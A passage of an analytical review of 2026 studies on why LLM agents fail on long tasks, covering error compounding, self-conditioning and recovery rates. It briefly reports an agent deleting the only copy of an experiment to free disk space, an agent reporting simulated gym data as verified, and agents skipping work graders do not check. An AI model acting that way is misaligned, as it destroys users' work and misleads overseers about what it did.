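*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the chance of an error given no earlier error of the same kind, which is the rate that belongs in the product. It tested Qwen3-8B, from the same model family that Sinha and colleagues tested, with thinking turned off. The model processed 400 records one at a time. If it had seen a record's code before, it had to report that. Otherwise, it had to increase a counter by one, copy the code and add two numbers.

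The counter never failed in 8,000 steps, and the reliability of copying and adding stayed about the same throughout. But the error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. At the earlier rate, about nine of the 20 runs would have reached the end without such an error, whereas only one did.

This rise was not due to self-conditioning alone. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier errors, the error rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, although eight errors are too few to be strong evidence. Part of the apparent decline in reliability came from the later steps being harder, not from length itself. Some late records repeated codes from 150 or 300 steps before, which could not happen early on. The model recognised recent repeats as well as before, but it began to mistake new codes for old ones once it had seen many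 codes. In larger versions of Qwen3, the late error rate was about 8 times lower at 14 billion parameters and 28 times lower at 32 billion.

The kind of text added can matter more than the amount. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, although the block made the model's input at step 100 only about 14% longer. In a later test over 200 steps, the same block broke the counter in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the software also supplied the correct count before each record. An agent whose tools return pages of irrelevant output might lose track in a similar way, but a counter in a small model that does not reason is very different from a working agent.

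### When a task can survive an error

Self-conditioning matters when the first error does not end the task. In Miranda's two-state process, an agent that goes off track on 1% of steps, and has a 10% chance of returning on each step while off track, is on track 91% of the time. If self-conditioning reduced the chance of returning to 2%, the agent would be on track only 67% of the time. The chance of never going off track would stay the same.

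Errors cluster in real agents. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They counted one thought, one action and its result as a step. In the runs with a label for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs.

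Some of this clustering must come from differences in difficulty. If an agent got 1% of steps wrong on easy tasks and 30% wrong on an equal number of hard ones, a step would be 2.2 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step, even if no error ever caused another. For difficulty alone to produce a ratio near 10, the error rate on the hard tasks would have to be about 90%. So earlier errors probably caused some of the errors behind the ratio that Rahman and colleagues found, but the ratio doesn't show how many of these were due to self-conditioning.

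An agent can also fail after a mistake without making any new ones. Serval raised the model's counter by 10 partway through a run, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each later step was correct by Sinha and colleagues' definition, since the model added one every time, but every later count was wrong. This kind of failure is common in longer work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of extended data analysis, attributes 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model, to problems specific to long tasks. The most common of these problems is a turn that is correct in itself but relies on a wrong result from an earlier turn.

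Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning by searching other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). These figures are rough, since an agent might also repeat a mistake because it lacks the skill to do anything else.

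The distinction affects which remedies work. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by showing the model only its most recent turns. This hides most of the old errors but keeps the latest total, which is enough for the model to continue. But in this task the model changes nothing outside its own history. If an agent saves a wrong date in a calendar, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't correct the calendar.

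Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents partway through filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, after the agent had saved a wrong entry. They then changed the history and had either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The model got 66% of upcoming entries right when given a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% when given a note with no useful information. Rewriting the history as though the agent had saved the right value, while leaving the wrong one in the grid, lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%.

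Pakhomov and colleagues did not measure self-conditioning directly. Their two edits also differed in more than truthfulness, because the model could see from the note, but not from the rewritten history, that something still needed fixing. Still, both edits contained the right value, and only the note, which left the mistake visible, helped.

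## Experiments that vary the number of steps

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in difficulty as well as length, so they cannot show the effect of length alone on success. An experimenter can instead lengthen a task by repeating an operation or adding subtasks, then compare the results with the multiplication rule. By that rule, an agent that finishes 90% of its 10-step tasks should finish 81% of 20-step tasks and 66% of 40-step tasks. Several studies from 2026 conclude that success falls at least this fast, but the figures in their own tables often contradict this conclusion.

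### Repeating one operation

The cleanest design builds a task by repeating the same operation. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine models and four families of synthetic tasks. In three families, the model receives instructions one at a time as it updates several account balances, follows one variable through a series of assignments, or edits a short piece of text. In the fourth, the agent uses tools to follow a hidden chain. It must inspect each link to find the next, so it cannot plan the route in advance. Tasks had between 2 and 32 steps (up to 16 for tool use, where the budget ran out), and Mittal analysed 10,664 traces.

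For each of the 36 combinations of model and task family, Mittal compared a geometric curve with a straight line and a threshold, where success stays high up to some length and then collapses. The geometric curve fitted best in 28. This is the most direct support for the multiplication rule in any of these studies, but with at most five lengths per combination, it only shows which of the three shapes came closest.

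Mittal reports the most dramatic result on the tool-use task, saying that every model falls from near-perfect success to near zero within 16 steps. But two of the nine models were never near perfect. Llama-3.2-1B failed every attempt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed 20% of 2-step tasks and 53% of 4-step ones. The best models' success rates did fall, but not geometrically. The last column of the table squares the success rate at 8 steps, which gives the multiplication rule's prediction for 16.

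| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on only 15 attempts. Even so, Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 87% to 13% is too large to be chance, and it looks much more like a threshold than the effect of a constant error rate. Some of the drop may have had little to do with reasoning. In 21% of traces across the study, the model at some point produced output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often on longer tasks.

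Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the hazard rate rises during a run. But as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the average includes runs that have already gone wrong, so it can fall even if the hazard rate is constant. Since Mittal says that agents rarely recovered from an error, accuracy should have fallen much further. For example, with a constant 10% chance of a first error at each step and no recovery, accuracy would average 59% over the first ten steps of a 30-step run and 7% over the last ten. The smaller drop suggests that Mittal's average combines cases in which a model almost always succeeds with cases in which it almost never does.

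That would also explain an odd set of projections. Mittal projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks from a mean per-step success rate of 61%. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is about 3 in 10²². Applying the rule to each case separately and then averaging the results would give figures like Mittal's. For example, if half the cases have a per-step rate of 99% and the other half 23%, the mean is 61%, but average success is 46% at 8 steps and 18% at 100.

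The pooled results for the three text-based families show the same pattern. On a geometric curve, doubling the length squares the success rate *S*, which multiplies the odds of success by S/(1 + S) and so at least halves them. In Mittal's pooled results, each doubling cut the odds by only about 36%. The decay may well be geometric for most models on most of these tasks, but the average over them is not, and a reader who applied the 61% to a real workflow would be badly misled.

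Mittal also tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. When the model saw only its recent history plus a carried-over state, each doubling of task length halved the odds of success, a steeper fall than with the full history. When all the instructions arrived in a single prompt, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as before. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, and that cutting the context is likely to make it worse. The single-prompt result is decent evidence that splitting the work into turns is not the cause. The other comparison is harder to interpret, because shortening the history also removes earlier work that the model may need. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where the latest turn held everything the model needed, a short history helped.

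None of the nine models was near the frontier in 2026. Three have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024. The lengths at which they collapsed are out of date, since gpt-oss-120b has completed 196 dependent tool calls in Pai and Xian's test. The shapes of the curves may still apply to newer models.

### Grouping tasks by human time

Khanal and colleagues used 396 more realistic tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four equal groups by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to two hours) and very long (two hours or more). Ten open-weight models attempted the tasks in 23,392 runs. With a standard agent loop, the average success rate was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones.

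Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer, and infer that an agent's errors are positively correlated. That would not follow even if success did fall that fast, because positively correlated errors are concentrated in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with no errors. They base their conclusion about success on two examples, assuming that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and long tasks four times as long. If success fell geometrically, Qwen3 30B would have passed 33% of long tasks, but it passed 22%. Mistral Nemo would have passed 29% of medium tasks, but it passed 12%. The next table shows the same calculation for all ten models.

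| Model | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, actual | Long, predicted | Long, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 88% | 96% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 65% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 37% |
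| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 48% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% | 2% |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models beat the prediction, including Mistral Nemo, one of the two examples. The margin is clearest for Mistral 24B. Among the strongest models, it is largest for DeepSeek V3, which passed 84.8% against a predicted 74%. On medium tasks, the four strongest models matched or beat the prediction, and five of the six weaker ones fell short.

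These comparisons are rough. DeepSeek V3's score on short tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 98%, and raising both ends to the fourth power gives a range of 59% to 92% for long tasks. Its actual score is compatible with both the multiplication rule and a slower fall. The table shows no general sign of scores falling faster than the rule predicts.

The assumed ratio of four is also too low if length is measured in human time. The quickest long task takes 30 minutes and the slowest short one takes 5, so every long task is at least six times as long as every short one. With a ratio of six, all ten models did better than predicted. Six of the ten also did better on very long tasks than on long ones, which is inconsistent with any constant hazard rate per minute.

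As further evidence of correlated errors, Khanal and colleagues cite runs that ended before the agent completed its first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1% of runs on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But an agent that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors. More likely, very long tasks are harder from the start. The experimental software may also have contributed, since it stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or kept repeating the same call, and long tasks are more likely to reach these limits.

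Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and calculate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% on very long tasks towards the 93% it scores on short ones. But 93% is the chance of completing one short task, and the agent has to complete all of them to finish the project. By the multiplication rule, it would complete four in a row only 74% of the time, which is below its 80% on undivided very long tasks. Splitting can still help if someone checks each part and repeats the ones that fail.

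The idea that agents do worse than a constant hazard rate predicts has spread anyway. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, attributes the shortfall to agents' limited ability to detect and undo early errors. But the multiplication rule already assumes that agents never recover from errors, so something else would have to cause a success rate below its prediction.

Other benchmarks also report steep declines on longer tasks, but the declines appear slower than a constant error rate would predict. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, measures length by the number of steps in a human solution. GPT-5 passed 43.6% of tasks with up to 5 steps, 31.4% of those with 6 to 10, and 14.1% of those with 11 or more. If the three groups average about 4, 8 and 12 steps, a constant error rate would turn 43.6% into 19% and then 8%. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026),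 which tests office and desktop work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, for which the half-life model would predict about 1%.

A better comparison is between short and long tasks of the same kind. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families, and measured each task's length by a reference solution so that an agent's unnecessary steps would not count. The average success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest. The paper reports this only as an association, because the longer tasks may also need more searching or have stricter safety rules.

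### Counting tool calls instead of minutes

Khanal and colleagues' results differ most sharply between kinds of work. The table shows the average score over all ten models, with partial credit for completed subtasks.

| Kind of work | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

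Scores on software tasks halved, while scores on document tasks hardly changed. This may be because the software tasks needed more tool calls, rather than because errors compound only in programming. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes needs only about 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same human length needs 15 to 25. In the examples that Khanal and colleagues describe, converting a small spreadsheet takes 3 to 5 calls, fixing a one-line bug takes 4 to 6, and adding a login system to a web application takes 15 to 25.

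From short tasks to long ones, the number of tool calls roughly quadruples in software and grows by perhaps half in document work. If a step is a tool call, the assumed ratio of four is about right for software and wrong for documents. A person who merges five long specifications spends most of the time reading, while a model can read a file in one call. If each call carries the same risk in both kinds of work, the software curve will be steep and the document curve nearly flat when plotted against human time.

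This can't be the whole explanation, because models differ in which kind of work they do worst on. On long and very long tasks together, Llama 3.3 70B passed 68% in web research but only 12% in software, while Mistral 24B passed 46% in web research and 70% in software. Kimi K2.5 passed between 79% and 84% in all three kinds of work. An agent's hazard rate per call evidently depends on whether it has the skills the work requires, and the stronger models have fewer missing skills.

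Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, offer a more careful way to count steps. They distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it requires, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Renaming 500 files is a lot of work, but a short script can do it in one turn, while repairing an unfamiliar server may take few commands but many turns. To estimate depth, they told agents their maximum number of turns and looked for the smallest limit under which a task still passed.

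Most of the 734 command-line tasks measured this way, which came from six existing collections, needed few turns. Of the automatically generated tasks that the main test model could solve, 94% needed no more than three. One collection's reported average is 16.3 turns per task, but its typical solved task needed only one, because the model could issue every command at once. The number of turns an agent takes therefore depends largely on how many commands it habitually issues per turn.

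Depth also predicted failure better than turn counts did. On the 105 solved tasks written or reviewed by people, deeper tasks had lower pass rates among other models even after Huang and colleagues controlled for the amount of work (a rank correlation of −0.31). Once they controlled for depth, the number of turns a model took had no measurable relation to difficulty. Tasks with a lot of work but little depth were no harder than small ones. These results are consistent with the risk lying in decisions that depend on earlier results, though deep tasks also tend to involve unfamiliar software, which makes a task hard at any length.

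### Adding subtasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthen tasks in four settings: websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need. Their test suite, HORIZON, joins up to four web tasks or five robot tasks into one. It lengthens operating-system and database tasks by inserting extra steps that the agent cannot skip, such as making a file read-only before making it writable. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced most of the more than 3,100 traces.

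Success held up or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few additions on websites and much later for databases and the operating system. Part of the first drop may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the original tasks. For websites and the operating system, they kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed in a baseline run. Some of these will be tasks that the model passes only, say, 60% of the time, so it would fail some of them on a second attempt even if they were no longer than before.

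Success fell most steeply on the robot tasks. As the tasks got longer, the GPT-5 models' success rate went from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If tasks of the second length had twice as many subtasks as the shortest tasks, and each subtask was equally easy, the rule would predict a success rate of at least 86%. The actual rates were lower partly because the model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved, so it could not notice a dropped cube and pick it up again. Joining the subtasks also created problems that the subtasks did not have alone. In one trace, the plan sends the gripper to a second cube while it is still holding the first, which cannot happen in a task with one cube.

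Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories:

- trouble in the environment, such as a page that had not loaded
- misread or unclear instructions
- bad planning
- false assumptions
- early mistakes that later steps build on
- forgetting a constraint that is still in the context
- losing information that no longer fits in the context

A language model assigned the categories, and on a sample of 40 traces it agreed with a human annotator more closely than two human experts agreed with each other. Planning errors were the most common. The paper argues that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but its main breakdown combines all task lengths within each setting, so it cannot show whether the mix of failures changes with length.

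Agents can also do much better than this on chains of subtasks, as they did in *APIFlow-Bench*. They passed 74% of attempts at its 20-subtask chains, averaged over nine simulated environments with 95 attempts each. In two of the environments, they passed only 4% and 18%. The failure counts imply that they passed about 92% in the other seven, almost exactly their score on single subtasks. In the two low-scoring environments, the agent had usually brought the system into the right state and then given a final answer that the grader rejected.

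In most of these environments, agents failed hardly more often with 20 subtasks than with one. However, successful runs made a median of only 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, because an agent that sees the final goal can skip intermediate work that the grader does not check.

A better measure is the share of runs that are still correct after each subtask, which gives the hazard rate directly. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) reports this for three-part office workflows. On workflows that cross several computer systems, 77.3% of attempts were correct after the first part and 61.4% after the second. So about 79% of the attempts that were correct after the first part also passed the second, close to the pass rate for the first part. On approval workflows, the largest drop came in the second part. With only three parts, differences between them probably reflect which part is hardest.

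Huang and colleagues built the most demanding chains and tested them on models from late 2026. Each of their 105 tasks has three to six segments, and the agent receives each segment only after passing the one before. Every segment contains at least one step where the usual method fails, so the agent has to read the output and try a different one. Later segments depend on earlier ones. When they removed the crucial step from a reference solution, the next segment also failed 84% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%.

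The paper summarises each model by its average pass rate per segment, which ranges from 88% for Sonnet 5.5 to 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Over six segments these become 47% and 16%, which the paper presents as small differences compounding. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't test whether the error rate is constant, because the 88% is a geometric mean of the pass rates for the six segments. Its sixth power is therefore close to the overall pass rate whatever the individual rates are. A model that passed 78% of the time on each of the first three segments and always passed the last three would have the same 88% average and the same 47% overall.

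The result is still a useful measure of how much agents had improved. Successful runs by Sonnet 5.5 took an average of 38 turns, so its 47% success rate corresponds to a failure rate of about 2% per turn, on tasks designed to cause mistakes.

### Stronger and weaker models

On the same set of tasks, one model's hazard rate can appear to rise while another's appears to fall. In Khanal and colleagues' study, the three strongest models lost nothing between short and medium tasks, then 8 to 17 points between medium and long ones. Mistral Nemo lost 41 points between short and medium tasks and only 4 more between medium and long ones. Mittal's tool-use task shows a similar contrast. Qwen2.5-72B passed nearly everything up to 8 steps, then its pass rate dropped sharply. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 100% at 2 steps to 7% at 4, then rose slowly to 33% at 16.

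Both patterns fit a single S-shaped curve. This curve would arise if each model has a rough limit to what it can do, and tasks of the same length vary in how close they come to that limit. As tasks get longer, success would stay high while nearly all of them are within the limit, fall quickly once the typical task exceeds it, and level off when only unusually easy tasks are still within it. A strong model tested on tasks of moderate length shows the first half of the curve, where success falls faster and faster, while a weak model shows the second half, where the decline slows. Neither half is much evidence about whether errors build on each other, and a researcher who tests a strong model only on short tasks will see no warning of the drop.

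The kind of task matters at least as much. The multiplication rule is most accurate on Mittal's text-based tasks, which repeat one operation and where one error can spoil everything after it. Success on the robot plans falls faster than the rule predicts, because each addition makes the plan harder as well as longer and the agent gets no feedback. On tasks where the agent can see results and respond, such as the software and API tasks, the stronger models mostly do as well as the rule predicts or better. Document tasks that take people longer involve only a few more steps, so errors have little opportunity to compound.

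## How agents notice and undo mistakes

Agents probably do better on tasks that give them feedback because they can repair some of their mistakes. Miranda's two-state process is the simplest model of an agent that can do this.

### An agent that can get back on track

Suppose an agent that is on track goes off with probability *e* at each step, and an agent that is off track returns with probability *r*. If a share *a* of attempts is on track now, the share after the next step is

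a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × r.

Suppose that at each step an on-track attempt has a chance *e* of leaving the track, and an off-track attempt has a chance *r* of returning. The share of attempts on track, *a*, stops changing when as many return as leave, so a × e = (1 − a) × r, which gives a = r/(e + r). With *e* at 5% and *r* at 50%, this share is 91%. Each step multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − e − r, here 0.45, so if all attempts start on track, the share gets very close to 91% within about five steps. The agent is then as likely to be on track at step 10,000 as at step 10. If the same agent could never return, only 0.6% of its attempts would be on track after 100 steps.

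Miranda's proposed experiment would also include a third model, in which the success rate is the same at every length. If the two-state process fits best, Miranda thinks the important comparison is between language models with and without a checker, rather than between language models and some other design. The experiment may be hard to carry out as stated, because the two-state process and the constant rate give almost the same predictions at every length beyond the first few steps.

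### When some errors are final

The two-state process lets an agent come back from anything. Suppose instead that 2% of its errors are unrecoverable. At an error rate of 5%, one step in 1,000 then ends the chance of success, and exponential decay returns at 0.1% per step. Over 100 steps, about 90% of attempts avoid a final error. (If the task stops at exactly 100 steps, some of these attempts will be in the middle of a repair, so only about 83% will be on track. A few spare steps at the end would close most of the gap.)

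The table shows the chance of avoiding a final error when 5% of steps go wrong.

| Task length | Every error is final | 2% of errors are final | 0.1% of errors are final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 steps | 5 in 10²³ | 37% | 95% |
| 5,000 steps | effectively zero | 0.7% | 78% |

Recovery slows the exponential decay in an agent's chance of success, but removes it only if no error is ever final. If 2% of errors are final, the half-life rises from 13 or 14 steps to about 690. The agent still has almost no chance of getting through 5,000 steps, the length in Hassabis's example. An even chance would require that no more than about one error in 360 be final.

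### What a recovery takes

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out what caused it, undo the damage, and have enough steps left to finish. Failing at any of these makes the error final, so the probabilities multiply here too. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each one, given that it succeeded at those before, it recovers only 41% of the time.

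Agents have trouble noticing mistakes that cause no visible failure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 traces of command-line coding agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one trace, GPT-5 tried on its second step to move into a project's repository, but the command failed without printing an error. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came on step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

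An agent can also misinterpret an error message. Another agent in the study, running on Gemini, had to create a shared folder. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and the system reported that sudo was not installed. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission to create the folder, so it created it somewhere else. In 24% of failed runs, agents spent most of their remaining steps, typically 21, trying to fix the wrong problem.

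An agent can undo a change to a file with one command if it has saved an earlier version, but undoing a deletion may be impossible. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) finds that agents that operate programs through a graphical screen seldom try to restore an earlier state by themselves, even when they could, and are bad at it when they try.

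Finally, an agent needs enough steps left to repair a mistake. A coding agent with a limit of 100 steps might discover on step 90 that it has patched the wrong class, and need 15 more steps to patch the right one. It can't finish the repair, even though it has noticed the mistake and knows how to fix it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resumed coding agents partway through failed runs, with only the steps that the original run had left. The agent ran out of steps in 31% of these 15,576 continuations. Part of the apparent inability to recover late in a run is therefore due to having fewer steps left.

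### How often agents recover

Errors are common in runs that succeed. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Overall, 34% of runs succeeded; without those recoveries, only about 10% would have. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching many sources, found errors in 36.9% of successful runs. Both figures depend on what the annotators counted as an error, but neither is compatible with the assumption that agents never correct themselves.

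*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,403 errors to see whether the agent repaired each one without help. Agents working in desktop programs and browsers repaired 54.8%, and agents in a separate set of web tasks repaired 32.8%. Repairs took a median of only two steps in the first group and three in the second. Newer models repaired a larger share of their errors. On tasks where all three of the desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

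A single return probability cannot produce these figures. The desktop agents never repaired 45% of their errors. If half of all errors were gone after two steps and the chance of repair stayed the same, only about one in 1,000 would be left after 20 steps. Some of the agents' unrepaired errors must have come too late in a run to fix, but the pattern suggests that agents usually repair an error soon or not at all. The model therefore needs a state from which the agent cannot return, and 2% is a very optimistic guess at the share of errors that lead to it. If the share were 45%, the agent with a 5% error rate would finish about 10% of its 100-step tasks instead of 90%.

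However, agents sometimes complete a task despite unrepaired errors. They completed 20.6% of the tasks in which they made errors and repaired none, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 60.0% of those in which they repaired all. Partial repair was thus no better on average than no repair, as expected if one remaining error is usually enough to fail a task. Easy tasks probably account for some of the jump to 60%, since errors on them are easier to repair and the rest of the work is easier too.

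Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their repairs. After recovering from one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. A simpler explanation is that an agent that can fix one kind of mistake can usually fix it again.

### A correct next step is not a recovery

The step-by-step labels that Rahman and colleagues collected seem to give direct estimates of *e* and *r*. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, and 59.6% of the steps after a wrong step were correct. On command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 41.9%. By the two-state formula, agents should be on track about 95% of the time in software engineering and 89% on the command line.

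After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task 72% of the time in software but only 19% of the time on the command line. The labels count a step as correct if it was sensible given what the agent knew at the time, even if it built on an earlier mistake. By this standard, the last step was correct in 84.1% of the failed runs. Miranda's test therefore has to define "on track" by whether the task can still succeed, which is much harder to label.

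The same data give a rough idea of how much recovery is worth. If 28% of first mistakes in software are final, an error rate of 3.0% becomes a hazard rate of about 0.8% per step, and the half-life rises from 23 steps to about 80. On the command line, where 81% are final, it rises only from 13 steps to 16. (This treats every later mistake like the first one, which is crude.)

Software agents had a better record because failing tests and error reports often exposed their mistakes, not because they noticed more themselves. Their own reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases. The command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. Across all the runs, agents caught a mistake without any visible sign of trouble only about one time in seven. The quality of an agent's surroundings may therefore matter as much for *r* as the quality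 of the model.

### Which mistakes persist

Wrong beliefs last longer than an agent's other mistakes. Zhao and colleagues traced 58% of the decisive errors in failed runs to information that the agent had but ignored, forgot or misread, or that it could have checked but didn't. The largest group, 31%, came from acting on an unverified assumption, such as that a command had worked. Only a third came from a lack of knowledge or skill.

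Visible signs of an error appeared about as often in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%). But agents responded to a sign before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This gap overstates the difference in how agents behave, because the annotators decided in hindsight when it was too late. In failed runs, they typically put that point just one step after the decisive error, which left the agent hardly any time to respond.

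Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for missed evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. In one run, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. No response in any of the 95 runs fully removed the error. Typically, the agents noticed that they were repeating the same steps and changed their next action, but kept the belief that had caused the repetition.

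That last result sounds worse than it is, because the study included only failures. A run in which a response removed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. In addition, more than half of the runs by one of the two main systems ended in a software crash, after which the harness printed an answer that no agent had given. Some of those agents might have recovered if the run had continued.

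Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by deliberately inserting an error and following every run in which it occurs. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the software changes one detail of the model's first tool call, such as London to Manchester, before running it. The agent cannot prevent this error, but it can notice that the result is about the wrong city. The small model that kept counting from Serval's altered total had no such sign that something was wrong.

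Agents sometimes persist in a mistake even after outside correction. In *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents that receive automatic advice when they misbehave, escapes from endless loops made up 39% of the recoveries. When agents failed to recover, the most common reason, at 37%, was that they ignored the advice.

Irreversible actions seem to cause far fewer failures than wrong beliefs. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their 2,518 runs, and three quarters of them were irreversible. That is about one irreversible action in every 1,600 steps. Some of those runs still passed, and so did the agent that deleted the experiment. Most errors that are never undone probably persist because the agent never notices them or never finds the cause. Better models could in principle catch more of these errors, though they still couldn't restore a permanently deleted file.

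This balance may not hold outside tests. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents did not affect any shared or outside system. An agent that sends emails and makes payments has many more ways to do something it cannot undo.

### What a mistake costs

Reading a trace can show that an agent made a mistake, but not how much the mistake reduced its chance of success. Shen and colleagues measured this reduction in failed runs where Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, had tried to fix bugs in real software. They rebuilt the exact state after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from the state before step 6, but none of 32 did from the state after it. The agent had only searched for a file in step 6, but the search led it to focus on the wrong part of the program.

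Four other models had marked a step in each failed run as the first mistake. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of these steps and found that the agent's chance of success did not drop at 64 of them. Recovery can't explain all 64 cases, because about a quarter of the marked steps came when the task was already lost. The estimates were also noisy. Most relied on 16 continuations from before the step and 16 from after it, so a drop of ten percentage points could easily go undetected. Still, only four of the 95 steps lowered the chance of success by 20 points or more, surprisingly few for steps that were supposed to explain a failure.

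In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the agent's chance of success declined gradually over many steps, with no single step accounting for as much as half of the loss. The two-state process can't represent this decline because it treats an agent as either on or off track. An agent in such a run has no single mistake to find and undo. In the other 17 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the loss.

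In all 47 runs, Shen and colleagues found a point of no return, after which they could be confident that the chance of success was below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the most damaging step, a longer window than the single step Zhao and colleagues inferred from reading traces. The two studies used different tasks, and Shen and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent passed on two to six of eight attempts, where recovery is most plausible.

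Starting again is the crudest way to undo a mistake, but it can work. Shen and colleagues picked 30 failed runs in which their measurements had at some point favoured a fresh start, and restarted the agent there with only the steps it had left. It succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on. It is hard to know when to restart without first running dozens of continuations.

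### Steps with no way back

Some designs deliberately remove the chance of recovery. A developer can split a task into single steps and give each one to a fresh copy of the model that sees only the current state, so that earlier errors don't mislead it. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of *n* pieces must swap places. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and the model's instructions included the winning strategy.

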